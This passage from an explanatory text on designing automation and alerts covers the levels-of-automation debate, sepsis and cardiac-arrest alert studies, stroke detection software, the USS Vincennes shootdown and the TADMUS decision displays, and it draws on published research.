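Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed and the procedure system had not. To test the trade-off, the system itself would have to become unavailable or suggest a wrong step. A fault-management tool that keeps working might well improve how people handle a stuck valve.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure of automation. The stuck valve also stopped the procedure system, because the conditions for its next step were no longer met. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that overly narrow and overly broad definitions both limit what models of human performance can explain, and used three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow ones. Endsley, who took Wickens's side on most other points, agreed with them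 that the valve scenario represented many real failures. Tools that stop and tools that give wrong advice raise different questions for a designer. If the cardiac-arrest software stalls because the caller has put down the phone, the dispatcher can see that it has stopped and has to take over, but if it confidently and wrongly reports that the patient is breathing normally, the dispatcher has to notice the error. The nuclear experiment provides evidence about the first situation but little about over-reliance on bad advice.

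Wickens and colleagues also noted that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure. An earlier experiment at a French simulator partly fills this gap. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that automated procedures made routine work more efficient there but did not affect failure performance, situation awareness or workload. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and all participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the procedure system.

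The two sides also disagreed about how to measure awareness. After each scenario, operators in the nuclear experiment rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that operators may have worked out by the end of a scenario what they had not understood when the fault occurred. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that experienced operators keep a running memory of events, and that the meta-analysis had itself used indirect measures. The second point has some force, because the meta-analysis counted following a machine's wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness, so its results for awareness and for failures are not fully independent.

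With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They reanalysed the experiment with data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They calculated that this analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, but it could still have missed a smaller one.

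The operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight, since the questions they answered came closest to the issue in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that operators may have disliked the system or not been used to it.

By 2024 the paper about automation failure had drawn fifteen commentaries and a long rejoinder. Endsley argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments that do not find it do not refute it, and that aircraft accidents show experienced crews losing track of what their automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson held that the model makes a general prediction, which its defenders should demonstrate with professionals doing realistic work. They also noted that none of the commentators had defended the usual laboratory test, in which the automation suddenly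 stops for no apparent reason.

Evidence from other complex work does not settle how far to automate. In a study of railway signalling, *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. In an air traffic experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with experience of controlling traffic used an aid that recommended manoeuvres. Their performance dropped markedly the first time the aid directed an aircraft into the path of another, though the drop was much smaller when they had a display of altitudes. The experiment did not compare this with the failure of a less automated aid.

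Designers also cannot be sure that results from older machines apply to AI. Macnamara (2026) notes that researchers first identified automation bias with systems that followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. AI tools adapt to new inputs, and many imitate expert judgement, so people may be more inclined to favour the tools' answers even when a human's would be more accurate.

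### The case against levels

Some critics doubt that levels of automation are useful for design, whether or not the trade-off exists. One problem is that real systems don't fit on a single scale. For example, an autopilot, an automatic throttle and a flight management computer can each be on or off, in many combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had first given their pilots rigid definitions of automation levels, then dropped them. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker whose group had spent several meetings on levels asked whether anyone there found the concept useful, and nobody did.

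Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty with their own data. Plant experts had sorted six simulator scenarios into high and low automation for a 1998 experiment. The two researchers later tried to reproduce that sorting from records of which automatic devices had been active and for how long. Different formulas gave different results, and the researchers could justify almost any classification.

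Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object to starting with a level of automation, because this treats work as passing from the person to the machine, as if more for one always meant less for the other. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they start from interdependence, or how the person and the machine rely on each other. Their method breaks a task into small parts and lists the abilities each part requires. For each ability, the designer rates how well the person could manage alone, how well the machine could, and whether either could help the other. Some of this help is essential because neither can do the job alone, while some just makes the work faster or more reliable.

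The designer uses the ratings to work out what each partner needs to observe and predict about the other, and how each can direct the other. On the kitchen call, the software may pick up a faint gasp that the dispatcher misses, but only the dispatcher can ask the caller to hold the phone near her husband's mouth. The software should therefore flag the uncertain sound, and the dispatcher should be able to have it analyse the next few seconds again, or ignore the sound if it turns out to be a dog. A designer who had only written "level 4" for selecting the decision could easily have left out all three features.

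The method's table grows quickly for a large task, and its ratings are judgements that the designer still has to test. The method also does not predict how much better or worse people will perform. David Kaber, whose defence of levels prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's article, argued that designers should not give up a useful framework without a replacement, and that researchers should make it more detailed. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), for example, continued in that direction by dividing the diagnostic work of nuclear operators into levels of automation. They used a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps and states of knowledge between noticing a problem and acting on it.

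### Picking a level to test

A designer can use both approaches by first mapping how the person and the software depend on each other, then describing the candidate designs by stage and level. For a tool like the one on the emergency line, a reasonable first candidate automates much of the listening and analysis and leaves the choice of action to the dispatcher. The robotic-arm experiment supports this design. The meta-analysis does too, though less firmly than its averages suggest. The air traffic experiment is a reason to test separately what happens when the software fails to mark a gasp.

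Whether to go further depends on how often the software is wrong and how much its mistakes cost. Suppose one design shows the probability of an arrest, and another uses the same analysis but also recommends an action. The recommendation is worth adding if

p < g / (g + l)

where p is the share of calls on which the software is wrong, g is the average gain from the recommendation on a call where it is right, and l is the average extra loss on a call where it is wrong. If the gain is 2 points and the loss 38, the limit is 2 / 40, or 5 percent. Software that is wrong on 2 percent of calls would justify the recommendation, and software that is wrong on 10 percent would not. (These figures are invented.)

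The meta-analysis contains only rankings, so g and l cannot be estimated from it. The designer has to measure them by having dispatchers use a prototype, both on calls where the software is right and on calls where it is wrong. The loss depends heavily on how often dispatchers catch a mistake in time. If they have no time to check, they will catch few mistakes, and a recommendation will have nearly the same effect as letting the software decide.

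## Setting alerts so that people can act on them

Alerting software usually calculates a score, such as the probability of a cardiac arrest, and interrupts someone when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. Moving it doesn't make the software better at distinguishing real cases from false alarms, so the designer has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

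Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without it who don't. A nurse looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the condition is.

### Choosing between two thresholds

Suppose software screens 1,000 hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and 20 of them (2 percent) have it. A nurse takes 3 minutes to check each alert. The hospital can choose between two thresholds, again with invented figures:

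| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 98 | 29 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Time to check all alerts | 5.7 hours | 2.1 hours |

At the lower threshold, the software wrongly flags only 10 percent of the patients without sepsis, but there are 980 of them, so it produces 98 false alerts and 16 correct ones. The same thing happens with almost any rare condition. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same threshold would produce 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones.

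Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one finds four more patients and adds about 73 alerts. Only one in 18 of these extra alerts is correct, compared with one in seven of all the alerts at the lower threshold. Checking them takes 3.6 hours, or about 54 minutes for each additional patient found. The lower threshold is therefore worth choosing if

benefit of finding one more patient > 18 × cost of checking one alert

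Spending 54 minutes of nurses' time to treat sepsis sooner is much easier to justify if the nurses have time to spare than if they would otherwise spend it with other patients who are getting worse.

This comparison assumes that someone checks every alert. If the nurses have only 3 hours, they can check 60. At the lower threshold, nurses who take alerts in the order they arrive will reach only about 8 of the 16 flagged patients with sepsis. At the higher threshold, they would find 12 and have almost an hour left. Checking the highest-scoring alerts first would help, but nurses can only rank the alerts that have already arrived.

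### How accurate sepsis alerts are in practice

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in 2021. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33 percent (the share of sepsis cases it flagged) and a positive predictive value of 12 percent (the share of flagged cases that were sepsis).

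Some of the model's correct alerts also came too late to help. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites a finding that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases overall, but in only 53 percent when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

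Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they found the threshold in each that gave a sensitivity of 60 percent.

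| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but sepsis was so rare there that four out of five alerts were still false. Oregon had a lower specificity but a higher positive predictive value, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The threshold scores differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases.

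The new version was more accurate than the old one at every site, and it flagged patients a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. But it can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 10 to 30 percent of the patients with sepsis already met the criteria by then. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports results for the same version that are close to those at the lower threshold in the invented example. In that study, 3.3 percent of patients had sepsis, and the tool had a sensitivity of 62 percent and a specificity of 87.6 percent, with about six false alerts for each correct one.

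These figures count each patient once, although the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold raised an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came in the 12 hours before sepsis.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false or repeated alerts tend to respond to them more slowly, less carefully or not at all, which is called alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. Some of this neglect is reasonable. A nurse who knows that six out of seven alerts are false may finish giving another patient's medicine before responding, but cannot know beforehand which alerts are true.

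One remedy is to silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that blocking further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number, but the share that were correct would stay low. Staff also might not get another alert if the patient gets worse during those eight hours.

A hospital can also block alerts that would not lead to new action. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses an Epic score for general deterioration to alert its rapid response teams (critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards). HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, reports that the software sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Rules like these save the team some visits without requiring a more accurate model.

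### Resetting thresholds when conditions change

An alert threshold that works well one month may not work the next. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model from three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it. Over that period, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 percent, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

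The researchers did not measure how many of the alerts were correct, and the count alone cannot show what a hospital should do. In the invented example, two very different changes could each raise the number of alerts at the lower threshold from 114 to 212, or 21 percent of patients:

| Change | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 patients have sepsis instead of 20 | 128 | 84 | 60% |
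| Specificity falls from 90% to 80% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

If more patients really have sepsis, the hospital should keep the threshold and find more staff to respond. If the software is flagging another disease as sepsis, the hospital should raise the threshold or switch the alerts off until someone corrects the model. Checking 30 recent alerts by hand would usually show which is happening, since about 18 would be correct in the first case and only 2 in the second.

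A staff shortage can justify a higher threshold even when the alerts are as accurate as before. Correct alerts may also prompt the wrong treatment. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and these responses may not suit patients with COVID-19. They argue that hospitals need to be able to assess AI alerts and disable them quickly. Designers should therefore settle in advance who has the authority to do this.

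### Why dispatchers did not act on cardiac-arrest alerts

Even a correct alert may not change what anyone does. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical dispatch centre of software much like the tool in the kitchen example. Every second during a call, a machine-learning model estimated the probability that the call involved a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed the threshold, the system randomly either displayed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or recorded the alert without showing it. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

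The researchers compared 654 flagged calls in which the patient had a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took an average of 20 seconds to recognise the arrest after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model identified 85.0 percent of arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for the dispatchers.

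The trial found no clear benefit partly because dispatchers without the alerts already recognized most arrests, missing only 32 of 336. Even perfect use of the alerts would have raised recognition by less than the 10 percentage points the trial was sized to detect. The counts are compatible with anything from a slight drop in recognition to a gain of about 7 points, so the alerts may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

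Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because 82 percent were false. Arrests made up only 0.7 percent of calls, so even with a specificity of 97.4 percent, the system produced thousands of false alerts. Alert fatigue from volume seems less likely, since the whole centre received only about five alerts a day.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and raised the possibility of more training. But if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised. A dispatcher who overruled an alert was therefore nearly always right, although missing an arrest does much more harm than sending an ambulance unnecessarily. The number of ambulances sent with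 lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7 percent, which a city might well accept.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the tool also did not explain its predictions, so a dispatcher who had just heard "he's breathing" could not see which words had triggered the alert. Under the trial's instructions, dispatchers could either ignore the alert or send the full response. An instruction to ask once more whether the breathing was normal would have added only a few seconds.

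The tool addressed only part of the delay. The average alert came 83 seconds into the call, after the American Heart Association's 60-second goal for recognising a cardiac arrest. About 15 of those 83 seconds were the police handing over the call. Once dispatchers recognised the arrest, they took roughly another 50 seconds to start giving CPR instructions. With the alerts, they gave instructions on only 65 percent of the calls.

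### Faster treatment for blocked arteries

An alert about strokes had a clearer effect. In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Specialists can remove the clot through a thin tube, a procedure called thrombectomy, and the sooner they do, the better the patient's chances. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied software that looks for these blockages on brain scans. Four stroke centres in the Houston area switched it on at different times, in random order except that the academic centre went last.

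The software analysed each scan in less than five minutes on average and sent an alert to the phones of the whole care team, who could look at the images and message each other in the same app. The alert often arrived before the images appeared on the hospital's own viewing system. The time from a patient's arrival at the hospital to the start of thrombectomy fell by 11.2 minutes, from about 100 minutes. Nearly all of this saving came after the scan, when the software could affect the timing.

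The trial included 243 patients, too few to show whether saving 11 minutes reduced disability. After 90 days, 42 percent of patients treated while the software was in use were living independently, compared with 32 percent of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 percent, which the researchers could not readily explain. An 11-minute saving seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

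The trial also did not measure how often the software raised false alerts or missed blockages, because it included only patients who had a thrombectomy. The researchers could not separate the effect of the alert from that of the messaging app. They suggest that staff may also have worked faster because their colleagues could see how each case was progressing.

More recent evidence also supports this but is weaker. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 84 patients treated before one hospital adopted the same company's software with 138 treated afterwards, and reported that the later group was treated faster. One of the researchers worked for the company. Hospitals are always trying to treat strokes faster, so some of the improvement might have happened without the software. Martinez-Gutierrez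 and colleagues had randomised the order of their rollout to reduce this problem.

### Whether sepsis alerts change treatment and survival

The best-known positive results for sepsis alerts come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins. In two studies from 2022, it flagged 82 percent of sepsis cases at five hospitals, and clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other patients with sepsis, and mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment. But the studies didn't randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts soonest for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat. The studies therefore can't show how many patients would have died without the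 alerts.

Randomised trials have had more mixed results. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two trials in which patients received antibiotics sooner, and *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes one that had no material effect. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial in Saudi Arabia, which used a simple rule instead of a machine-learning model.

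| Alert | Trial | Result with the alert, compared with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department warning, with automatic notice to a pharmacist | 598 patients in one hospital | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
| Machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital | 574 patients | 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, instead of 60.1% |
| Septic-shock alert using two machine-learning models | Sites switched on in random order | No difference in early treatment (39.0% and 38.9%) |
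| Rule-based alert on Saudi wards | 60,055 patients; wards switched on in random order | Adjusted risk of death 15% lower, but 3.2% died instead of 3.1% |

In the Saudi trial, the alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure, or a changed mental state. It went to the nurse and the physician, who were expected to acknowledge it, assess the patient and consider treatment. Nurses and physicians each acknowledged the alert for nearly three-quarters of flagged patients. Flagged patients were more likely to receive intravenous fluids within 12 hours on wards where staff received the alert than on wards where it was hidden (14.4 against 6.8 percent).

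Because every ward started without visible alerts and switched later, patients with alerts were more likely to be admitted during the worse months of the pandemic. On admission, 11.8 percent of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2 percent of patients without visible alerts. The researchers had good reason to adjust for time, but the finding of a lower risk of death depends entirely on that adjustment being right. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises research on intensive care, also notes possible harms. More patients on the alerted wards started dialysis, and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on.

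Studies without randomisation tend to report better results for alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling only randomised trials (seven, with 3,409 patients in total) gives a similar estimate, but the true effect could be anything from a large benefit to a small harm. In those trials, patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average with alerts.

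The newest large study, from RWJBarnabas, was not randomised either. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after 11 hospitals began sending deterioration alerts directly to rapid response teams. The teams saw patients during 37.5 percent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 percent. The hospitals also trained staff and added other alerts, and the researchers credit the whole programme for the fall in deaths. Epic's deterioration score is one of the less accurate of its kind, so if the alerts helped, the response to them probably mattered more than the accuracy of the score.

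### What made people act

Who received the alert seems to have made a large difference. In Houston, it reached specialists who might not yet have heard about the patient, while in Copenhagen it reached a dispatcher who had been listening to the caller for more than a minute and had usually formed an opinion. Without an alert, the emergency department's pharmacist and the New Jersey rapid response teams would also have become involved later, or not at all. For the kitchen call, the designer could also send the alert to one of the dispatcher's colleagues, who could get an ambulance moving while the dispatcher keeps asking about the husband's breathing.

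An alert also has to come early enough for the recipient to act on it. A sepsis alert that comes three hours early allows time for an examination and a blood test. The Copenhagen model's lead is only about 20 seconds. The 8-second check in the earlier time budget would leave about 12 seconds, and no time would remain if the dispatcher needed to ask two more questions.

A clear next step helps because the recipient doesn't have to work out what to do with a probability. The stroke team knew that a confirmed blockage meant preparing for a thrombectomy. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes another study of Epic's deterioration score, in which each alert prompted the nurse and physician to meet about the patient. The researchers compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who were probably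 similar otherwise. The alert and meeting together reduced the share of patients who later needed more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points, though this result applies only to patients near the threshold.

None of these studies varied the recipient, the lead time or the next step on its own, so the evidence for each is indirect. The Copenhagen alert had a clear next step and still made little difference, perhaps because that step was a large one to take on an alert that was usually false.

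Designers can measure lead time before showing dispatchers any alerts. The Copenhagen and Saudi researchers ran hidden alerts for their control groups. A dispatch centre could do the same for a few weeks, recording when each alert would have appeared and when the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest without it. If most correct alerts come after the dispatcher has started CPR instructions, lowering the threshold may bring them sooner, but it will also produce more false ones.

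## Helping people understand the situation

An alert draws attention to a problem, but the recipient still has to work out what is happening. Software can help by combining information otherwise spread across several screens and spoken reports, and by showing how it has changed over time. If the evidence is ambiguous, the display should present more than one explanation. It should also mark missing or old information and show the tool's confidence level. The crew of the USS Vincennes had little of this help in 1988, when they mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter.

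### What the crew of the Vincennes saw

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 that was descending towards them. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the report of the US military's inquiry, compares the crew's testimony with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor.

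The first missile hit 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the ship's radar detected the aircraft. Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing a gun battle with Iranian small boats. When one gun jammed, the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off desks in the control room.

| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's computer | What the crew did or believed |
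|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | Had listed the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy"; one operator checked the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Reported a military identification code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Told the regional commander that they would engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers held fire; warnings continued |
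| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Heard reports that the aircraft was descending; Rogers decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Launched two missiles; several operators later recalled an altitude of about 7,800 ft |

The F-14 report came from a single signal. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 sent only a civilian one. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it took off, but his equipment kept monitoring the area around the airport after the aircraft had left, because an operator had to move the monitored area by hand. The equipment picked up a military code once, possibly from an aircraft on the ground. Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the symbol on a large screen. The label did not show that it was based on one brief signal, or that the ship's main computer had never linked a military code to this aircraft.

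The large screens showed the contacts from above and could not display altitude in real time. Each operator could see a selected aircraft's altitude on a small readout, but had to remember earlier figures to know whether it was climbing. The officer who kept reporting a descent had a readout that would have shown a climb. Fogarty suggested that the officer might have confused altitude with distance, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. The two numbers were easy to confuse in the last minute, when the aircraft went from 12,000 feet at 14 miles to nearly 13,000 feet at 10 miles, so only the distance was falling. Navy medical specialists instead proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief.

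Other evidence correctly suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer saw it slowly climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. About 18 miles away, the captain of USS Sides judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. But Flight 655 seemed less likely to be an airliner because it had left 27 minutes behind schedule and was three or four miles from the centre of the corridor, whereas Rogers had usually seen airliners keep to the middle. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but one of the large screens showed it as a single line.

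Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. In an endorsement attached to the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat anyway, since it was unidentified, approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

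Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested marking aircraft as ascending or descending. These changes would have helped anyone who looked at the screens. But the officer who passed the reports to Rogers already had the correct altitude on his console, and did not check it because he trusted the people reporting. Software that compared their reports with the radar data and flagged contradictions would address this failure more directly.

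People away from the ship also misunderstood the situation. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the admiral who gave permission to fire on the boats did not know that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters. After Fogarty's findings came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first public account had described the airliner as diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor.

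### Laying out rival explanations

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first watched other experienced crews in simulators and saw them make similar mistakes. Officers remembered climbing aircraft as descending, confused contact numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and kept their first assessment of a contact even after new information contradicted it.

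In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe the prototype display that followed, which they designed for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. An earlier analysis had found that 87 percent of the information exchanges officers used to assess a situation involved matching it to something familiar, much as fire commanders do, and another 12 percent involved building a story to explain what the officers saw. The prototype supported both, with pictures for quick recognition and a more detailed panel for puzzling cases.

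One of the pictures plotted a contact's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed the contact's path whenever an officer selected it. It also showed the range of the contact's weapons and of the ship's own. An officer could see at a glance that a contact was climbing, without remembering earlier altitudes. In an updated version, an arrow showed whether altitude was rising or falling, and older data appeared in grey. Each alert showed its age instead of the clock time, because officers wanted to know how old it was.

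The detailed panel, called Basis for Assessment, helped officers compare rival explanations. As Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, it listed the evidence for and against a conclusion such as "threat" or "non-threat", the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it, and what was unknown. The designers wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Officers could also use the assumptions to decide what to do next. For example, if "threat" depended on the aircraft carrying a missile, the captain could send a friendly aircraft to look.

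Some of the evidence about Flight 655 might have looked like this in such a panel:

| Evidence | If it is an attacking fighter | If it is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| One military code, minutes ago | Fits | Assume that it came from another aircraft |
| Civilian code throughout | Assume that the fighter is posing as an airliner | Fits |
| Steady climb | Assume that it will attack from high up or dive later | Fits |
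| No answer to warnings | Fits | Assume that the pilot is not listening on that frequency |
| No departure due at that time | Fits | Assume that the flight is late |
| No radar signals from the aircraft | Assume that its radar is off | Assume that its weather radar is off or the ship has missed it |

The last row doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because both aircraft carry radars that the ship could have detected. Counting the remaining rows is a poor way to use the table. It would favour the fighter by three to two, even though a late flight is ordinary and a fighter that climbs steadily towards its target and sends an airliner's code is much stranger.

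A panel like this can still mislead. Software would probably have listed the stray military code as evidence, so an officer would need to see when and where the ship received it. The method also starts from a fixed set of conclusions, so it cannot help with an explanation that its designers did not include.

The designers generally showed officers the state of a contact and the reasons for an assessment, instead of only telling them what to do. Officers who tried early versions had asked for the raw data when deciding whether to fire. A tool can also give a probability for each explanation, but this is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 contacts rated "80 percent likely to be an airliner" turn out to be airliners. Even a calibrated probability does not show whether it is based on one brief signal or several minutes of consistent data. An officer with time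 to wait needs to know this, because an estimate based on a single signal could change a lot in the next half-minute.

### Testing the display with naval crews

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios presented many contacts in a short time, many of them hard to identify. Five other experts had decided which contacts were most important.

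| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Important contacts identified | More at the early and middle checks; no difference late in the scenario |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings to threatening contacts and use of targeting radar on them | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Fewer per minute |
| Share of messages about important contacts | No significant difference |
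| Officers looking at the prototype | 66% of checks made once a minute |
| Officers' ratings | 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness; 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use |

The fall in messages suggests that officers got basic facts from the screen that they would otherwise have asked for. They asked fewer questions about speed, altitude and identity, but not about a contact's position on the map, probably because the researchers had not linked the prototype to the map.

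The experiment gives only weak support for displays of rival explanations. The researchers tested all the panels together, and officers mostly used the ones for quick recognition. Officers rated Basis for Assessment as a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the researchers did not report whether teams with the prototype made fewer such attacks. That result matters most after Flight 655, because the crew of the Vincennes acted in time but mistook an airliner for a threat.

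Officers disliked another panel, a set of coloured squares that compared a contact with typical threats, and the designers dropped it. The last TADMUS experiment combined the display with training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. A difference between the groups could come from the display or the training, although five pilot teams had used the display without the training.

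### Guidance from a language model

A language model can summarize many readings in a few sentences. This saves people from gathering the information themselves, but they have to look away from the scene to read the summary. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, measured both effects in a computer game.

Thirteen people each played three 15-minute rounds, two with a language model's guidance and one without. They searched rooms with locked doors and fires for victims whose health was getting worse. Players earned 10 points for a healthy victim, lost 10 for picking up a decoy and lost 20 for a dead victim. In the guided rounds, a player could press a key to get directions from the model, as one sentence or a short briefing. The model gave more reliable guidance when it received a table of objects, their distances and which ones the player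 could reach than when it received a map made of symbols or a description in ordinary language.

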